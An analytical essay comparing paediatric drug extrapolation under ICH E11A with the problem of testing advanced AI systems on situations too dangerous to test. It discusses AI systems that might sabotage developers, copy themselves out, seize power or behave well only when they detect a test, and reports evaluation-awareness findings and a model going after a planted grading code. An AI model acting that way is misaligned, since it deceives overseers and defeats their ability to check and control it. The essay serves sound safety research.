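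Very small models offer a partial substitute, because their size limits how much they can have memorized. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes two that competed on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. One has 7 million parameters and solved 45% of the puzzles, and the other has 76,000 and solved 20% to 34%. Both do their task-specific learning on each puzzle when they are given it, so their scores cannot come from a vast hidden collection of similar puzzles. But these models solve only grid puzzles, so their success is weak evidence of what a large language model does with unfamiliar inputs.

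Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark is a better test for large systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. A preview of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that version was released. Both versions test reasoning with basic concepts people learn early in life, and both avoid language and specialist knowledge. The skill did not carry over, even though these similarities suggested that it would, at least in part, because the new version also required exploration and planning over many steps. The benchmark's designers had foreseen this and added interaction for that reason.

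## When the missing data cannot safely be collected

The camera's engineers can safely collect the night images they are missing, because a wrong prediction on a stored image hurts nobody. In other cases, collecting the missing data would put people at risk. A company that has shown a drug to work in adults cannot give it to thousands of children just to find out what happens. The developer of a very capable AI system cannot give it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does. The company and the developer still have to make decisions about cases they have not observed.

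### From adults to children

Drug regulators have agreed on how to argue in this situation. ICH's *Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), known as E11A, is a guideline from an international council that harmonises the rules for testing medicines. The US FDA adopted it as final guidance that December, under the title *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation*. The guideline calls the people already studied, usually adults, the reference population, and the children who might receive the drug the target population. These correspond to the training and deployment distributions.

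A company has to argue that the two populations are similar in three respects:

- Disease: whether it has the same causes, symptoms and course in both.
- Pharmacology: how the body absorbs, distributes and removes the drug, and how the drug acts on the body.
- Response to treatment: whether the same exposure to the drug brings a similar benefit.

ICH treats similarity on each of these as a matter of degree, and the weaker or less certain the similarity, the more data the company must collect from children.

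The argument often works for only some patients. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. A company can extrapolate to children with this condition and make no claim about the others, much as a researcher trims a study population. Biology can also rule out extrapolation. If infants lack a certain receptor for their first six months, a drug that acts only on that receptor will not help them during that time, however well it works in adults.

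### Matching the exposure

ICH's examples of strong similarity are infectious diseases and partial onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. If the evidence is good that the same amount of drug in the blood has the same effect at any age, the company may not need a trial to show that the drug works in children. It can match exposures instead:

1. Use the adult data to find the range of exposures that is effective and safe.
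2. Use a model of how body weight and the maturity of the organs affect the drug to choose a dose for children.
3. Give that dose to a group of children, often a small one, and measure the concentrations in their blood.
4. Check whether the exposures fall in the adult range, and use the model to adjust the dose if they do not.

Under a common rule, the rate at which the body clears a drug grows with weight to the power 0.75. A 20 kg child then clears a drug at 39% of the rate of a 70 kg adult. If the adult dose is 400 mg, the child needs 156 mg for the same total exposure. Reducing the dose in proportion to weight would give 114 mg, which would make the exposure 27% too low. Weight alone predicts clearance less well in newborns, because their organs are still maturing.

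This is extrapolation through a mechanism, as in the study of anaesthesia without surgery. It combines concentrations measured in children with the link between concentration and benefit found in adults. ICH describes other designs for cases where that link is less certain.

| Study in children | What it measures | What still rests on the adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure matching | Drug concentrations | That the same exposure has the same effect |
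| Biomarker study | Concentrations and a biological sign of the drug's effect | That this sign predicts a real benefit |
| Trial without a control group | How treated children fare | Part of the case for what counts as success |
| Randomized trial | How children fare with and without the drug | The case for a smaller trial than adults needed |

In a few cases, ICH accepts that existing data are enough. For diseases such as anthrax and plague, where nobody can collect clinical data, animal and laboratory evidence may have to support the claim that the disease is similar.

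### How much the adult data count

A trial in children is often too small to be conclusive, so ICH allows companies to add adult results but give them less weight. Statisticians describe this weighting by an *effective sample size*, which is the number of children who would provide as much information as the down-weighted adult data.

Suppose 20 of 40 children respond to a drug, compared with 65% of adults, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that more than 40% of children respond. The children alone give an estimate of 50%, with an interval that starts just below 35%, so the trial fails. If the adult data count as 20 more children, the estimate rises to 55% and the interval starts at 42%, so the trial succeeds. A *tipping point analysis* finds the amount of borrowing at which the conclusion changes, which here is 13 children. The regulator can then ask whether adults and children are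 similar enough to justify giving the adult data about a third of the weight of the trial data. Khan and colleagues' search for the largest L that preserves a conclusion works the same way. Both methods show how strong an assumption the conclusion requires, but neither tests whether that assumption is true.

Borrowing is hard to defend in this example, because the children responded less often than the adults. ICH warns that such a discrepancy may limit how much a company can borrow, and it always wants the children's results analysed on their own. It also warns that pooling the two groups can let the adult data dominate the estimate and hide a real difference.

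Regulators used to reject almost any extrapolation of safety. ICH now permits it, but adult data cannot reveal harms that only children can suffer. Corticosteroids can slow growth while bones are still lengthening, and even a trial of a million adults would not show this. Small studies in children also miss rare harms. If none of 100 children suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. ICH therefore expects some companies to keep collecting long-term safety data after approval.

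The argument for similarity between adults and children is open to objection because the company seeking approval writes it, and much of it rests on clinical judgement. But refusing to extrapolate would not keep the drug away from children. Once adults can get a drug, doctors often prescribe it to children without an approved paediatric dose, which also makes it harder to recruit children for a trial. A dose matched to measured exposures is usually better than each doctor's guess.

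### A test that nobody can run

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), describes a similar gap for advanced AI systems. He calls a situation a *dangerous input* if the system could succeed at "rogue" behaviour in it, such as sabotaging its developers, copying itself to outside computers or taking over the world. On a *safe input* it has no such option. His name for the central problem is "generalization without room for mistakes". The argument runs as follows:

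1. Developers can train and test a system freely only on safe inputs, because on a dangerous one a failure could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. If they then use the system where dangerous options exist, they are relying on it to reject those options.
3. Its conduct on safe inputs has to predict its conduct on dangerous ones, and the prediction has to be right the first time.

Developers deliberately leave dangerous inputs out of the data. Suppose two systems behave identically in every safe test, but only one would refuse a real chance to seize power. No amount of safe testing can tell them apart, just as no archive could distinguish the two worlds in the night-image example.

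The covered region also shrinks as systems improve. A system with strong hacking skills, for example, may be unsafe to run behind ordinary computer security, even for a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore tightened isolation and monitoring of the model, even for internal use, and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

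Pessimists expect a system's skills to carry over to dangerous inputs better than its good conduct does. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions almost everywhere, but it does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every training situation. Some problems may also stay hidden until they are dangerous, since a system has little reason to consider overpowering its operators before it could succeed.

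Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce strange, inhuman drives that score well in training and lead to catastrophe outside it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants that the drives may well be strange, but replies that a system need not share human values exactly, as long as it follows instructions and refuses rogue options on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He points out that image classifiers make errors no person would make and are still reliable enough for many uses outside their training data. He also thinks people who treat bad behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as evidence for pessimism should count good behaviour there as evidence against it.

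This is a fair reply to the claim that values must be perfect. But the comparison with image classifiers doesn't help much with the first dangerous input, because users learned where classifiers were reliable by seeing them fail. Carlsmith's comparison with a friend has a similar weakness. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. But that confidence draws on long experience of other people, many of whom did have the chance, and we have no such record for advanced AI systems.

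### Safe situations as stand-ins

Developers can first test the system on other shifts. Carlsmith imagines a system that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and a forbidden button that would help it with almost any task. Its developers train it not to press the button, but leave fans of several other teams out of the training. If it ignores the button when it first meets fans of those teams, there is no special reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

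OpenAI ran a test of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. The result is good evidence about how the model handles new attackers, but weaker evidence about how it would behave when it could itself do irreversible harm, because those situations may not resemble the shifts that developers practised on, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

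A more direct approach is to build a situation that only looks dangerous, which Carlsmith calls a *fake rogue option*. An engineer might leave a password where the system will find it, one that appears to open a bank's computers but opens only a copy of them. If the system could not tell the difference, the test would cover the dangerous case. Carlsmith doubts that developers can count on this, because a system smarter than its testers may notice the deception and wait for a real opportunity.

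Tests can at least resemble ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample this large can measure fairly rare failures, but only on similar tasks.

Another option is to widen deployment gradually. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before any internal use, then restricted its use for a time before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. Similarly, ICH encourages companies to enrol adolescents in adult trials, whose results can then help extend the findings to younger children. Carlsmith adds that developers should avoid making a system more capable at the same time as they give it dangerous options, because it is easier to predict what a kind person will do with a new opportunity than what the same person will do after taking an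 intelligence-enhancing drug. He also hopes that each generation of trustworthy systems can help make the next one safe, so that no single step is very large.

Small steps help if behaviour changes gradually, which is the Lipschitz assumption again. But the system's options may not. At some step the system can do irreversible harm for the first time, and the earlier steps contain no example of that.

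Evidence from inside the model could fill part of this gap. Researchers can study a network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as deception, to try to learn how it reaches decisions. If they understood this process well enough, they could predict the network's outputs on untested inputs, as pharmacologists predict the effects of untested doses. They are far from understanding it that well. Carlsmith worries that current methods can't rule out that researchers have missed something important, and that some of what a network computes may have no explanation people could understand.

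### When the model recognises the test

All the stand-ins lose value if the system can tell that they are stand-ins, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Even if a test copies real use in every detail, a model may still detect it, and then its behaviour when it does not detect a test remains unobserved. The year printed in the corner of the camera's images was harmless because the classifier's errors did not depend on it, but a model's behaviour may depend on whether it detects a test.

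Recent models do recognise tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This figure is based on the model's internal activity. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 also found significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models.

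A 29% recognition rate matters mainly because recognition isn't random. If it were, a model that passed 1,000 tests and recognised 290 of them would still have passed 710 unrecognised tests, enough to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.30% for the full set. But according to the same summary, the clearest cases of Mythos Preview saying it recognised a test came mainly from scenarios designed to suggest a test and from the most extreme ones, such as telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it. The tests closest to the dangerous inputs are therefore among the most likely to be recognised.

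Researchers can try to measure the effect by suppressing a model's internal representations of being in a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's results for that model from February 2026. With the representations suppressed, the model was modestly more willing to assist with misuse and to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and other tests changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more prone to such misuse in real deployment than it appeared in tests. Alternatively, Anthropic suggested, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in real use as well, in which case suppression would remove a safeguard that remains in deployment. The method was also imperfect, since it made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unexpressed awareness of them.

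In its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching. The best available estimates therefore suggest that recognition does not yet explain most of the good behaviour seen in tests. These estimates come from low-stakes situations, so applying them to high-stakes ones is also extrapolation.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how a good score can be ambiguous when a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one set of hacking exercises, the model proves its success by finding a hidden code, and OpenAI planted a second code in the software that ran the test. Sol went after the planted code most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the setup was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at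 least half of the runs. This reasoning does not prove that Astra would have acted differently otherwise, but the result is consistent with both a model that respects limits and one that suspects a trap. Six days after publishing its report, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

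### A gap that can respond to the test

Children's biology differs from adults' because of growth, so the argument that the two groups are similar can be wrong. But children's bodies do not adjust to give the regulator a favorable result. A child's liver removes a drug at the same rate whether or not a researcher is measuring it.

A capable AI system might behave differently in deployment because it can tell deployment from a test. If it behaved well whenever it judged that it was being tested and badly otherwise, it would produce the flipped labels of the impossibility theorems. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences have to study a subject that may be trying to mislead them. He considers ruling out such deception the hardest part of the problem, because a system that hides its aims will try to look just like a safe one.

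ICH wants the results of each paediatric programme to inform later ones, so drug regulators can learn where they were wrong to rely on adult data. They can also restrict a drug if a harm appears after approval. An AI developer can similarly learn from minor failures, but not from a system that has permanently escaped human control.

Unlike paediatricians, AI researchers can run the same system on an enormous range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time and alter the system's internal activity. Carlsmith thinks such testing may one day justify more trust in a roughly human-level system than in a person with the same power. He adds that being more trustworthy than a person is not enough if the remaining risk is too high.

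A regulator who finds the similarity argument too weak can require a trial in children, but an AI developer cannot safely run the equivalent trial. The cautious choice is therefore to keep the dangerous options away from the system and give up any work that depends on them. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that a smarter-than-human system with strange drives might reject those options, but he too calls relying on this extremely dangerous.
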